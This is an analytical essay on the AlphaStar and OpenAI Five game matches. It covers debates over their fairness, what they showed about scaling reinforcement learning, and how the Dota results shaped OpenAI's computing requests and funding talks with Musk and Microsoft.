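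OpenAI Five could also read the health and attack strength of every unit in sight at once, while a person has to click on them one by one. An article on the technology site Motherboard called these advantages "basically cheating". It compared the program to a team with telepathy and the kind of programmable mice that have got human players disqualified from tournaments. The telepathy comparison exaggerates but is partly apt, because five copies of one network with nearly the same view could coordinate without talking.

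Berner and colleagues accepted that the program saw everything at once, but did not think this significantly biased the comparison with people. They added that it lacked a few small pieces of information that human players could get. Their judgment may be right for long-term strategy, which they wanted to study, but it is harder to believe for the split-second plays that Cook described.

The rules were a separate problem. In the first half of 2018, OpenAI Five played a simplified Dota with an invulnerable courier for each hero and no fights against Roshan. Players objected on forums, and Canaan and colleagues say this pressure led OpenAI to drop most of the restrictions before The International that August. From then on, both teams used the normal courier and could fight Roshan.

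Two restrictions remained in the match against OG in April 2019. Both teams had to choose from the same 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and neither could use the Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style or Necronomicon. These four let a player temporarily control several units at once, and OpenAI removed them to avoid the technical work of supporting that. OpenAI Five also still relied on hand-written rules to buy its items, while OG's players bought their own. The rules probably did not help OpenAI Five win, but they meant it was not playing the whole game.

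The restrictions on heroes and items applied to both teams, but they disadvantaged the humans more, since only the humans had learned the full game.

In response to criticism, OpenAI brought its matches closer to Dota 2's normal rules but kept its program's direct access to the game's data. DeepMind had played by StarCraft's normal rules from the start, though only with Protoss and on one map. It responded to criticism by later making its program's view of the game and its actions more like a human player's.

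### A fair contest and a useful measurement

Canaan and colleagues think people usually call a contest unfair when one side gets a big advantage from something that should not affect the game. Strength should decide a weightlifting contest, for example, but it would be unfair to let physically stronger chess players start with extra pieces. They list seven ways a match between a person and a program can be unequal. All the examples in the table except the last come from the StarCraft and Dota matches.

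| Kind of fairness | What both sides would need | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form | OpenAI Five read every visible unit's health at once |
| Output | The same ways of acting, with the same speed and precision | AlphaStar could not misclick |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | AlphaStar's agents each played for up to 200 years of game time |
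| Knowledge | The same access to what others have learned | AlphaStar began by copying recorded human games |
| Computing | The same computing power | Each AlphaStar agent trained on 16 of Google's AI chips |
| Psychology | The same exposure to nerves and tiredness | MaNa could get nervous and AlphaStar could not |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the wider world | A beginner can guess that a dragon is dangerous |

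In contests between people, the rules mostly deal with input and output. People call it skill when a human player has practised more, knows more or stays calmer than an opponent, but they may call the same advantages unfair in a program.

This helps to explain why AlphaGo caused much less argument. A person entered Lee Sedol's moves into the program and placed its stones on the board, and nobody thought a camera and a robot arm would have made the match fairer. AlphaGo had enormous advantages in practice and computing power too, but seeing the board and placing a stone are trivial for both sides in Go. People could therefore take AlphaGo's win more or less at face value, but they needed to know something about effective APM to judge AlphaStar's result.

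Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need a program that was more or less a human being, with a human body and a human past. They do not think this makes the results meaningless. After a program reaches a milestone, researchers often repeat the result with fewer advantages for the program, as DeepMind did between January and October 2019.

A referee has to decide whether one side had an improper advantage, while a donor or researcher who wants to know how fast AI is advancing has to decide which abilities the result is evidence of. A match can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

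DeepMind used a new agent in every game against TLO and MaNa. Young, replying to readers, said this wasn't cheating but took away one of the humans' strengths, since they couldn't use what they had learned in one game in the next. Some readers thought it was perfectly fair, arguing that professionals also prepare several strategies for a match and that AlphaStar learned nothing between games either. Whether it was fair as sport is debatable, but it clearly made the matches a worse measurement, because neither player faced the same agent twice.

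How much speed matters depends on what one wants to measure. If the question is whether AI can plan ahead with incomplete information, superhuman bursts of speed make AlphaStar's wins much weaker evidence, because the speed could explain the wins instead. Korzekwa says AlphaStar showed either that AI can plan over the long term, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or that some tasks that seem to need these abilities do not need much of them.

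Speed should count in judging how well AI could compete with people outside games, where nobody has to limit a program to the speed of a human hand. Canaan and colleagues point out that acting very often and taking in huge amounts of information could be extremely useful in real-world problems. They also cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that it was good for AlphaStar to find a strategy that made the most of its strengths, because DeepMind wanted methods for solving such problems. Someone who worries about losing control of AI has little reason to be reassured that a program won through speed and precision rather than wisdom. The objections about fairness are good reasons to doubt that AlphaStar had surpassed professionals at strategy, but weaker reasons to ignore the program.

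### Did the dispute reach donors?

The dispute spread beyond gamers. Korzekwa's study came from AI Impacts, which had published the early figures on AI safety spending, and he sent his survey to effective altruists, among others. Their movement supplied much of the field's money, so people close to the donors were discussing AlphaStar's speed within weeks of the announcement.

It is much less clear that donors cared about the dispute. Korzekwa was interested in how to measure AI progress, Young in whether DeepMind had exaggerated, and Canaan and colleagues in how to compare people with machines. None of them connects the dispute to a funding decision. Karnofsky's 2016 remark about the money and hardware behind AlphaGo is a small precedent for a donor considering how a game result was achieved, but he still counted AlphaGo as progress.

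The timing also makes unfairness a weak explanation for why donors didn't give more. By the end of October 2019, DeepMind had largely answered the two biggest complaints about AlphaStar. If those complaints had been holding donors back, some should have responded over the following year, but the grant records show no broad rise in awards. The dispute could still have had an effect by spoiling the first impression, because in January 2019 people who might have discussed what AlphaStar meant for the future of AI were arguing about how fast it clicked.

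### The Grok challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is a five-against-five game much like Dota 2. The proposal included limits like the ones AlphaStar's critics had wanted. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and its reaction time and click rate would be limited.

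These terms are stricter than any OpenAI or DeepMind accepted, because both companies' programs received data directly from the game. The match still would not be equal in every respect. Even a program that works from a picture can judge whether an enemy is within range of a spell more accurately than a person can, as Canaan and colleagues note. Musk's terms also don't limit how much Grok could practise.

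The South Korean team T1, which had won the game's world championship three years in a row, replied that it was ready. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, wrote "let's discuss". Sheep Esports reported that the date and players were undecided, and that the former professional Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng had promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok. Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* (2025) reported that T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December that his team could win. He thought instinct and teamwork might still give people the advantage.

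The match does not appear to have taken place. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) shows that xAI had not yet released Grok 4.8 or Grok 5 in November 2026. By then, Musk was comparing his models with Anthropic's and predicting that Grok 5 might take the lead within months.

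## What did the results show about scaling reinforcement learning?

OpenAI thought the way it had trained OpenAI Five was more important than how the program played. It had started the Dota project expecting to need new algorithms, but it beat the world champions with an existing one, PPO, run for months on an unusually large number of computers. If that approach works in general, progress in AI depends mostly on how much computing power companies will pay for, and people who worry about advanced AI should expect it sooner. The Dota result gives them much less reason to act if the approach works only in games.

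### OpenAI's case for scale

Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed that a program could not learn to plan over long periods without a fundamentally new method, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets intermediate goals, such as capturing a tower, and another part works out the actions. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that ordinary PPO had been enough. OpenAI measured how far ahead a program looks by the "half-life" of a reward, the delay at which the reward counts half as much as an immediate one. OpenAI Five's half-life had reached five minutes, compared with at most half a second in the original PPO experiments.

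Its play at the time fitted this explanation. The commentator Blitz thought it was about as good as the median human at last-hitting, which means landing the killing blow on a creep to earn gold. But its choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy, which often required giving up immediate gold for later control of the map.

After the match against OG in April 2019, OpenAI stated its conclusion more boldly: "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Berner and colleagues estimate that training had by then used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, so the total was about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. OpenAI Five had also played about 45,000 years of Dota, compared with about 3.3 years for a person who plays eight hours a day for ten years.

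The 770 figure covers only the processors that adjusted the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Running the network during games and simulating the games each cost about as much. The figure also leaves out false starts and any training before OpenAI's last restart from scratch, so Berner and colleagues advise treating it with great caution.

OpenAI's main evidence for scale was that OpenAI Five lost its matches in August 2018 but won in April 2019. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute, and found that the later version won 99.9% of games against the earlier one. But OpenAI had also enlarged the network and given the program more items and more information, and it ran the comparison on the newest version of Dota, which the older program had not trained on. These changes probably don't explain most of the later version's advantage, but they make it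 impossible to say how much came from longer training alone.

Before the five-against-five program existed, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman predicted that faster hardware would let researchers scale up their models and see "qualitatively different behaviors" (Y Combinator interview, *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, November 2017). On the podcast Cheeky Pint in June 2025, he recalled that the Dota team had doubled its processor cores every week and that performance had doubled with them.

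### What the experiments measured

OpenAI's published experiments show a less regular pattern than Brockman remembers. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of increasing the batch size, the amount of recorded play that each training update uses. A larger batch needs more processors, both to play the games and to learn from them. If doubling the processors halved the training time, the total computing needed to reach a given skill level would stay the same.

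With a batch eight times as large, OpenAI Five reached a fixed skill level only about 2.5 times as fast, so it used 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much computing. If each of the three doublings helped equally, each sped up training by a factor of 2.5^(1/3), or about 1.36. The test covered only early training, and the researchers did not retune the other settings for each batch size. They suspect that large batches help more later in training, when the problem gets harder. Even at this rate, the extra computing could be worthwhile, since OpenAI estimates that the smaller batch would have stretched a two-month training run to five months or more.

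More processors helped only if engineers also kept the data fresh. Games take up to two hours, and early in the project the machines sent their data only when a game finished. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and learning from the old games was often useless or harmful. In later tests, data only a few minutes out of date slowed training significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times might prevent the program from becoming competent. Berner and colleagues concluded that data quality mattered even more than the amount of computing. OpenAI's "scale" therefore includes a lot of engineering, which the company described as the bulk of its research effort.

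The rerun was trained from scratch with 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total, and beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. This is the clearest evidence that the amount of computing did not determine skill by itself. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) counts the result as a fivefold improvement in efficiency within three months. It also reports a much slower trend in image recognition, where the computing needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months since 2012.

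The comparison is a bit unfair to the original program, though, because the rerun began with the final version of the network and the game. Much of the apparent gain in efficiency came from not repeating the project's mistakes. But the gain still matters for forecasting AI from computing budgets, because a competitor who knew what OpenAI had learned could have built a stronger program for a fraction of the cost.

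Human knowledge could also substitute for computing. When OpenAI rewarded its one-against-one program only for winning, the program learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, weaker than OpenAI's best version.

Berner and colleagues hypothesised only that their methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams (one where each side's gain is the other's loss), as long as computers can run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Few jobs meet those conditions. No one can run a hundred thousand copies of a hospital to see which treatments work, and one doctor's success doesn't require another's failure. OpenAI acknowledged that the huge amount of experience its methods needed could be impractical to collect outside simulation. Its best counterexample was a robot hand that learned to turn a block entirely in simulation and could then turn a real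 one.

OpenAI Five showed some flexibility within Dota. Although it had trained only with copies of itself, it could play on a team with humans without further training, which surprised OpenAI. But this was still the same game with the same heroes. In 2018 OpenAI had hoped that systems that could solve complex video games would be highly general, but the slow progress with 25 heroes suggested that OpenAI Five was not very general even in Dota.

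### AlphaStar needed more than scale

DeepMind's experience with StarCraft gave less support to the idea that existing methods only needed more computing power. Berner and colleagues thought AlphaStar had matched or slightly exceeded the scale of OpenAI Five, but AlphaStar still needed human games and the league. DeepMind also found many earlier approaches ineffective with so many possible actions, so it developed a new algorithm for learning from games played by an older version of an agent.

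DeepMind tested plain self-play only in experiments smaller than its main run, so much more computing might have made the league unnecessary. But together the two projects suggest that scale worked well once human knowledge, in the rewards or in recorded games, had got the program past random play, which is a weaker claim than OpenAI's.

### Was there a wider trend?

The best-known argument for taking scale seriously was OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually known as "AI and Compute", published in May 2018, a month before OpenAI announced OpenAI Five. It estimated the computing used to train well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a major competition in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Over that period, the computing used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or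 roughly tenfold a year.

OpenAI argued from this trend that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing safety and the malicious use of AI, though it did not claim to know how long the growth would last. Anyone who accepted this argument could have acted on it before OpenAI Five had beaten any opponents.

The later game results added little to the trend. The figures below come from OpenAI, except those for AlphaGo Zero and the language model GPT-3, which come from *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. The entry for the Transformer, the network design used in today's language models, is for the paper that introduced it.

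| System | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.0058 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 0.089 | 8 × 10^18 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1,860 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 770 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI Five rerun | 2019 | 150 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

If the largest training runs had kept growing tenfold a year, the largest in April 2019, eighteen months after AlphaGo Zero, would have used about 59,000 petaflop/s-days (1,860 × 10^1.5), over 70 times OpenAI's figure for OpenAI Five. The figures may not all count the same work, and including the machines that played the games might triple OpenAI Five's total, but neither would come close to explaining the gap. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest training runs had grown by less than one doubling between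 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings on the old trend.

Some readers had expected the growth in computing to end. *On AI and Compute*, a summary of early reactions, describes one by Garfinkel, who was pessimistic about the trend's implications largely because he thought it would soon have to stop. OpenAI had also acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it. The trend therefore supported urgency less than it seemed to in 2018, although spending on large training runs later began growing again. The table also shows that the amount of computing a system used is not a good measure of its importance. OpenAI Five used over 8,000 times as much as the original Transformer, which had far more influence on later AI.

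Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019, a month before the OG match. He argued more broadly that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing had been the most effective by a large margin. His key premise was that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if it won't, so they build in human knowledge to get results sooner.

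Dota is a fairly good example of Sutton's lesson, since a simple general method did what many people thought would need a specialised one. But cheaper computing explains only a small part of the growth OpenAI measured in the computing used for the largest training runs. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, it grows about sixfold in five years, while the largest runs grew 300,000-fold in that time. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers' willingness to pay for more chips and run them in parallel. Sutton's premise of cheaper computing therefore supports slow, dependable improvement, but the rapid growth of the 2010s depended on budgets. Both laboratories also built human knowledge into their programs, and neither tested whether enough computing would replace it.

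Gwern went further than Sutton and counted the game programs as evidence for a general theory of intelligence. According to this theory, the "scaling hypothesis", intelligence comes from simple networks and learning methods applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Problems that seem to need clever new designs are said to disappear as networks, data and computing grow. Gwern's examples include OpenAI Five, whose training became stable with batches of millions of time steps, and AlphaStar, which reached human level through hundreds of competing agents that covered the possible strategies.

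Gwern thought that OpenAI was betting on this hypothesis and that DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers still had to invent the right algorithms piece by piece and then scale each one up. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits what each laboratory wrote about its game program. The argument is weakened by its reliance on a long list of successes, which does not show how often scaling fails. Gwern, once highly sceptical of the idea, also knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

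### Progress in games, or towards general intelligence?

The LessWrong post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, published days after DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, argued the opposite. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of things people can. The post called it impressive that reinforcement learning worked at all in a game with so many possibilities, but attributed AlphaStar's wins to excellent unit control and a few well-practised plans. Its key premise was that AlphaStar could not think "if I do X, they could do Y, so I should do something else". Instead, the league replaced agents that did X with agents that did better against Y. That process copes only with strategies that some agent in the league has tried, and covering everything a human might try would take an impossible amount of computing.

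The main examples were mistakes AlphaStar made. In several games, it trapped its own units behind buildings. In one of these, it was playing Terran, a race that can lift buildings off the ground, but it destroyed a building to free the units and then started rebuilding it before they could get out. The author also thought the Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if expected, so AlphaStar's other agents never met a good Zerg player late in the game and did worse against human Zerg players as a result.

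The best objection in the LessWrong replies was that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find. AlphaGo Zero's network played Go at a professional level without search and could handle positions that hadn't come up in training. The commenter therefore saw no difference in principle between strategy in Go and in StarCraft. AlphaStar's network had about 80 million parameters, and the commenter guessed that matching a human might take a trillion to a quadrillion. The more important questions were how large the network had to be and whether it could learn by copying people instead of by expensive reinforcement learning.

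Another commenter answered that AlphaGo Zero had learned from the results of search, which taught it about lines of play that never came up in its games. StarCraft's hidden information ruled out that kind of search. The first commenter thought search made training perhaps ten times faster but did not change what a network could learn. Neither had an experiment to settle the question. MuZero, a DeepMind program that appeared later that month, provided part of the answer by learning its own model of a game and searching with it, but its main tests included nothing like StarCraft's hidden information.

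The post's author had suggested that DeepMind was giving up without beating the best players, but withdrew this after a newer version of AlphaStar soon won four of five show matches against Serral, the 2018 world champion. The author kept the rest of the argument because AlphaStar still placed buildings badly and had trouble late in the game. In the one game it lost, it kept making the same units after Serral had built an army that beat them. Serral was not playing on his own equipment, and another player at the event reportedly won seven of ten games against AlphaStar, so the 4–1 score probably overstates how hard it was to beat.

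François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, made a more general objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in November 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the experience it needed. By this definition, a win at Dota is weak evidence of intelligence, since developers can train a system to play almost any game well with enough practice data. OpenAI Five looks very inefficient because it needed 45,000 years of play.

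Chollet's definition is useful for judging how close a program is to human intelligence, but less useful for judging how dangerous it is. A system that is good at breaking into computers is no less dangerous because it needed a thousand lifetimes of practice to learn how. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had limited practical importance in 2019 because few valuable tasks came with a simulator in which a program could practise that much.

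### How reinforcement learning came back

From 2019, attention moved to language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, a process called pre-training. GPT-3, announced by OpenAI in May 2020, used nearly five times the computing that OpenAI counted for OpenAI Five. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, while OpenAI Five had needed weeks of training to play a few extra heroes. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Gwern found that larger models were still improving as expected. Scale mattered a great deal, but at that point it was most productive when applied to prediction rather than self-play.

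In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes the company's early plan to turn games, websites and eventually whole computers into environments where programs could learn by reinforcement learning. The plan produced OpenAI Five and the robot hand but never came close to producing a program that could use a computer, and skills learned in one environment did not transfer to another. Yao thinks this was because the programs lacked prior knowledge of the world, which language models get from text.

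Yao found in 2019 that prior knowledge alone was not enough when trying to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to play text-based adventure games. The model needed millions of steps to improve at one game and could not apply what it had learned to the next. People do better because they can think before acting. A player who reads that a dungeon is dangerous may decide to look for a weapon, and then work out that it is probably in a locked chest. To solve this, Yao let models write out such thoughts as one of their possible actions, so that they could apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar situation.

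Large-scale reinforcement learning returned in late 2024 with reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1. In a simple version of the method, a pre-trained language model tries a maths problem many times and writes out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. If the model gets even five attempts in a hundred right, it has something to learn from. An untrained network would write random text and almost never get one right. DeepMind had the same problem when it tried to train AlphaStar without human games.

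Reasoning models therefore start training more like AlphaStar than OpenAI Five. The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers took an existing pre-trained model, trained it further on examples, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. AlphaStar also learned by imitation before trial and error, though it imitated only StarCraft play. OpenAI Five's random start had seemed to show how little human knowledge a program needed, but it did not become the standard approach.

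Some of the engineering clearly resembles that of the Dota project. OpenAI used separate machines to play games and to update the network, and both ran continuously. INTELLECT-3's training software similarly supports asynchronous inference, which lets the model produce new attempts while other machines update it. Any such system still has to deal with a problem OpenAI faced, which is learning from data that an outdated network produced. The resemblance doesn't prove that today's developers got the idea from Dota.

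Scaling reinforcement learning also still improves performance, with diminishing returns. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports sustained, "log-linear" improvement from its training method. This means that if ten times the training adds five points to a score, the next five points require about another tenfold increase. The model has a trillion parameters, the bottom of the range that the LessWrong commenter guessed in 2019, although it uses only 35 billion at a time. Most of its knowledge comes from pre-training, which is close to the "copying" that the commenter suggested as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

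The LessWrong post's author later argued in a comment that GPT-3, like AlphaStar, lacked anything like a causal model. That is hard to reconcile with the results language models achieved after developers added reinforcement learning. Yao lists gold-medal results at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, where contestants have to solve unfamiliar problems. Scaling up AlphaStar's method might never have produced these results, but the post was wrong if it implied that general reasoning would need a fundamentally different kind of network.

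People who have worked on reinforcement learning still disagree about how far it generalises. Yao writes that it "finally generalizes", because one recipe now works for software, mathematics and using a computer. Ashvin Nair, who was an intern at OpenAI in 2017 and later worked on o1 and its successor o3, disagrees in Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). He thinks reinforcement learning does not generalise beyond the kinds of tasks used in training. They may both be right, since a recipe can work in many fields even if developers have to supply new practice problems for each one. OpenAI Five was an extreme case of the limitation Nair describes, because it had no knowledge from outside Dota.

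## Who acted on the Dota 2 and StarCraft II results, and what did they pay for?

The people known to have reacted most strongly to the Dota results were OpenAI's own leaders and backers, who wanted to buy computing power. Most of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and later accused of abandoning its non-profit mission. A jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both sides published private emails and notes to support their case, but each chose what to publish, so the record has gaps. No similar archive exists for DeepMind, and far less is known about who reacted to AlphaStar.

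### How Dota changed OpenAI's plans

In February 2016, a month before AlphaGo beat Lee, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He thought large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI (2024) published both emails, and says it learned from the Dota project that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined.

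Sutskever wrote in his June email that each Dota experiment was using more than a thousand processor cores, although the program played only the one-against-one game and its neural networks were extremely small. Adding more computers kept improving its play. He expected the five-against-five game to need experiments at least ten times as large, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, within one or two months. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

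In July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12m, plus $5m to $6m to run for a year. This first step would have cost more than the $10.5m that AI Impacts forecast for the whole AI safety field in 2017. Sutskever expected the hardware budget to grow exponentially from there, and thought general AI would ultimately need less than $10bn of hardware.

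He had other reasons besides Dota. Most of his July argument was that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had needed faster hardware to work. His recent examples came from other companies. Google had used about a hundred times the usual amount of computing to improve the design of an image classifier, and Facebook had spread the training of one model over 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. OpenAI's leaders might well have reached the same conclusion without Dota, but the project gave them direct experience of the problem and a next step whose cost they could estimate.

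OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations, and its need for money soon raised questions about its legal form. On 13 July 2017, Brockman noted after a meeting with Musk that they had agreed a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. At the same meeting, they agreed to announce the Dota program around The International. Eight days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, a plan commentators often link to AlphaGo, and called it perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company making both AI and hardware from 2018.

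The program beat Dendi on 11 August. That night Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that it was time for OpenAI's next step, adding, "This is the triggering event." Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk supported a for-profit company, especially after the Dota win (Miller, 2026). Brockman was defending OpenAI against Musk when he testified, but the email supports his account. Since both men had already been discussing the change for a month, the win probably affected when the negotiations started more than whether they happened.

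In the negotiations, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the company. Sutskever and Brockman objected that this could leave one person in absolute control of general AI. On 20 September, Musk broke off the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to the non-profit. He estimated that he had provided about 70% of OpenAI's cash.

One safety donor may have considered giving more at this point. On 22 September, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that, according to Altman, someone called Holden had disliked the for-profit plan and might offer a larger sum if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman had mentioned $100m, but nothing was firm. Holden is almost certainly Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation had awarded OpenAI $30m that year. The grant records show no second award on that scale, and the possible offer concerned OpenAI's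 structure, not its success at Dota.

Brockman still hoped that games would bring in money. In private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he hypothesized that OpenAI would be in a "totally diff world" after the robot hand and five-against-five Dota. He thought it would need at most $150m in 2018. Gabe Newell, co-founder of Dota's maker Valve, gave OpenAI over $20m and was the only member of its informal advisory board in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. The article does not report when he gave the money or why.

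### What Microsoft paid for and what it refused

OpenAI also asked Microsoft for cheap access to its cloud computing service, Azure, for the Dota project. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents on the two companies' relationship, and PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes at length from a Microsoft email thread from August 2017 to January 2018. OpenAI made at least four separate requests.

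| When | What OpenAI wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2016 | $60m of computing over three years for $10m | Microsoft agreed |
| June 2017 | 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs, in a phone call from Musk to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella | Sources disagree |
| August 2017 | About $300m of computing at list prices, for five-against-five Dota | Microsoft refused |
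| After that refusal | $35m to $50m of extra computing, through a partnership with Xbox | The Xbox team was interested but would not cover the cost |

Altman described the 2016 Microsoft deal to Musk as a $50m donation, the difference between the $60m list price and the $10m OpenAI paid. Microsoft expected to lose $15m on it over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use up its allowance in half that time. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had absorbed a $15m loss, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft mainly wanted publicity and customers for Azure and was not trying to fund AI safety, but it gave up more on this one discount than the AI safety field expected to spend in 2017.

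The accounts disagree about what Nadella promised Musk in a June 2017 phone call. PC Gamer's article on the Dota win reports that Musk's lawyers told the court he asked Nadella for more discounted computing and "Nadella agreed". GeekWire's account relies on an email Musk sent to his OpenAI colleagues after the call. Musk wrote that Nadella had only promised to talk to his cloud team, and that he thought there was a good chance they would do it. This email is better evidence than a summary his lawyers wrote for a trial years later. Musk thanked Nadella on the day of the win and promised to tell people about Microsoft's help, but the 2016 discount is enough to explain that.

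Microsoft's discounts do not seem to have covered the 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores that trained OpenAI Five, although the same PC Gamer article implies that they did. GeekWire reports that OpenAI hired Google for the next stage of the Dota project after Microsoft turned OpenAI down. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

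Altman made the $300m request within weeks of the win over Dendi. He told Nadella that the five-against-five project would lead to major breakthroughs and proposed a joint team. Jason Zander, a senior executive in Microsoft's cloud business, calculated that the deal would lose about $150m and called it a "non-starter". Microsoft would have needed at least $500m in extra revenue to justify it, according to Windows Central. Zander's projected loss was about 14 times what AI Impacts expected the AI safety field to spend that year.

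Microsoft had other objections besides money. Its marketing staff had understood from Nadella that the company did not want to promote machines beating humans. Zander thought they were taking this too literally, and he would have gone ahead if Microsoft could reasonably have counted the loss as a marketing expense. Nadella could not see how OpenAI's research would benefit Microsoft's own work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained in January 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough towards general AI.

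Microsoft's executives worried most that, if they refused, OpenAI might go to Amazon, criticise Azure in public, and then share some big innovation with a competitor. One executive called this the worst case. PC Gamer attributes the remark to Zander, while Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* attributes it to Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist. In the published excerpts, the executives discuss Dota as a question of cost, publicity and competition, and only Horvitz brings up the dangers of AI.

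### Two private remarks about danger

Horvitz wrote in the same thread that he had spoken to Brockman and suggested a project in which AI would extend people's abilities instead of beating them. Brockman was friendly but did not seem very interested. Horvitz suspected that the Dota work was "motivated by a need to show how AI can crush humans", and that this came from Musk's wish to demonstrate why everyone should worry about AI.

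Musk had given Horvitz some reason to think so. Within hours of the win over Dendi, Musk wrote on Twitter that people who were not concerned about AI safety should be, and that AI was a much bigger risk than North Korea. But OpenAI's published emails show other motives for the project. In 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months so that talented researchers would take notice. Sutskever thought self-play was a key path to general AI because it could push agents to become more intelligent without limit. Shum guessed that Altman wanted to beat human champions because DeepMind had done so. Horvitz may have been right about Musk, but his theory does not explain why the rest of OpenAI worked on Dota.

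The other remark is more direct evidence that the results changed someone's expectations. On 23 April 2018, two months before OpenAI announced OpenAI Five, Zilis sent Musk an update after talking to Altman. She wrote that the program's sharp improvement was apparently making people at OpenAI worry that general AI would come sooner than they had thought. People usually credit AlphaGo with this reaction. The account is third-hand, since Zilis was repeating what Altman had told her about his staff, and she gave no names or numbers. The staff's worry was not about a particular year, so PC Gamer is too quick to treat it as mistaken because general AI had still not arrived by 2026.

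One reason no visible safety funding followed from any worry among OpenAI's staff is that outside donors did not know about it. Both emails stayed private until the lawsuit, when it was far too late to act on them. Musk's tweet was public, but he did not ask for money or propose any research in it.

Musk could have acted on Zilis's email, since he had paid for most of FLI's research grants in 2015. But by April 2018 he had left OpenAI's board, and he was more worried that Google would build general AI first. To someone with that fear, faster progress is a reason to spend more on building AI. He had told OpenAI's leaders in January that they were certain to fail relative to Google without dramatic action. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

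OpenAI's leaders saw building general AI as part of making it safe, so they could treat a larger computing budget as spending on safety. In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman argued for more work on safety and control, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the same email he said that over the next three years OpenAI had to build its own AI chips, a huge data centre and the best software team. The team would divide its time between algorithms, public demonstrations and safety. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety within those three years, at least in broad strokes, which gave him little reason to look for large sums for safety research elsewhere.

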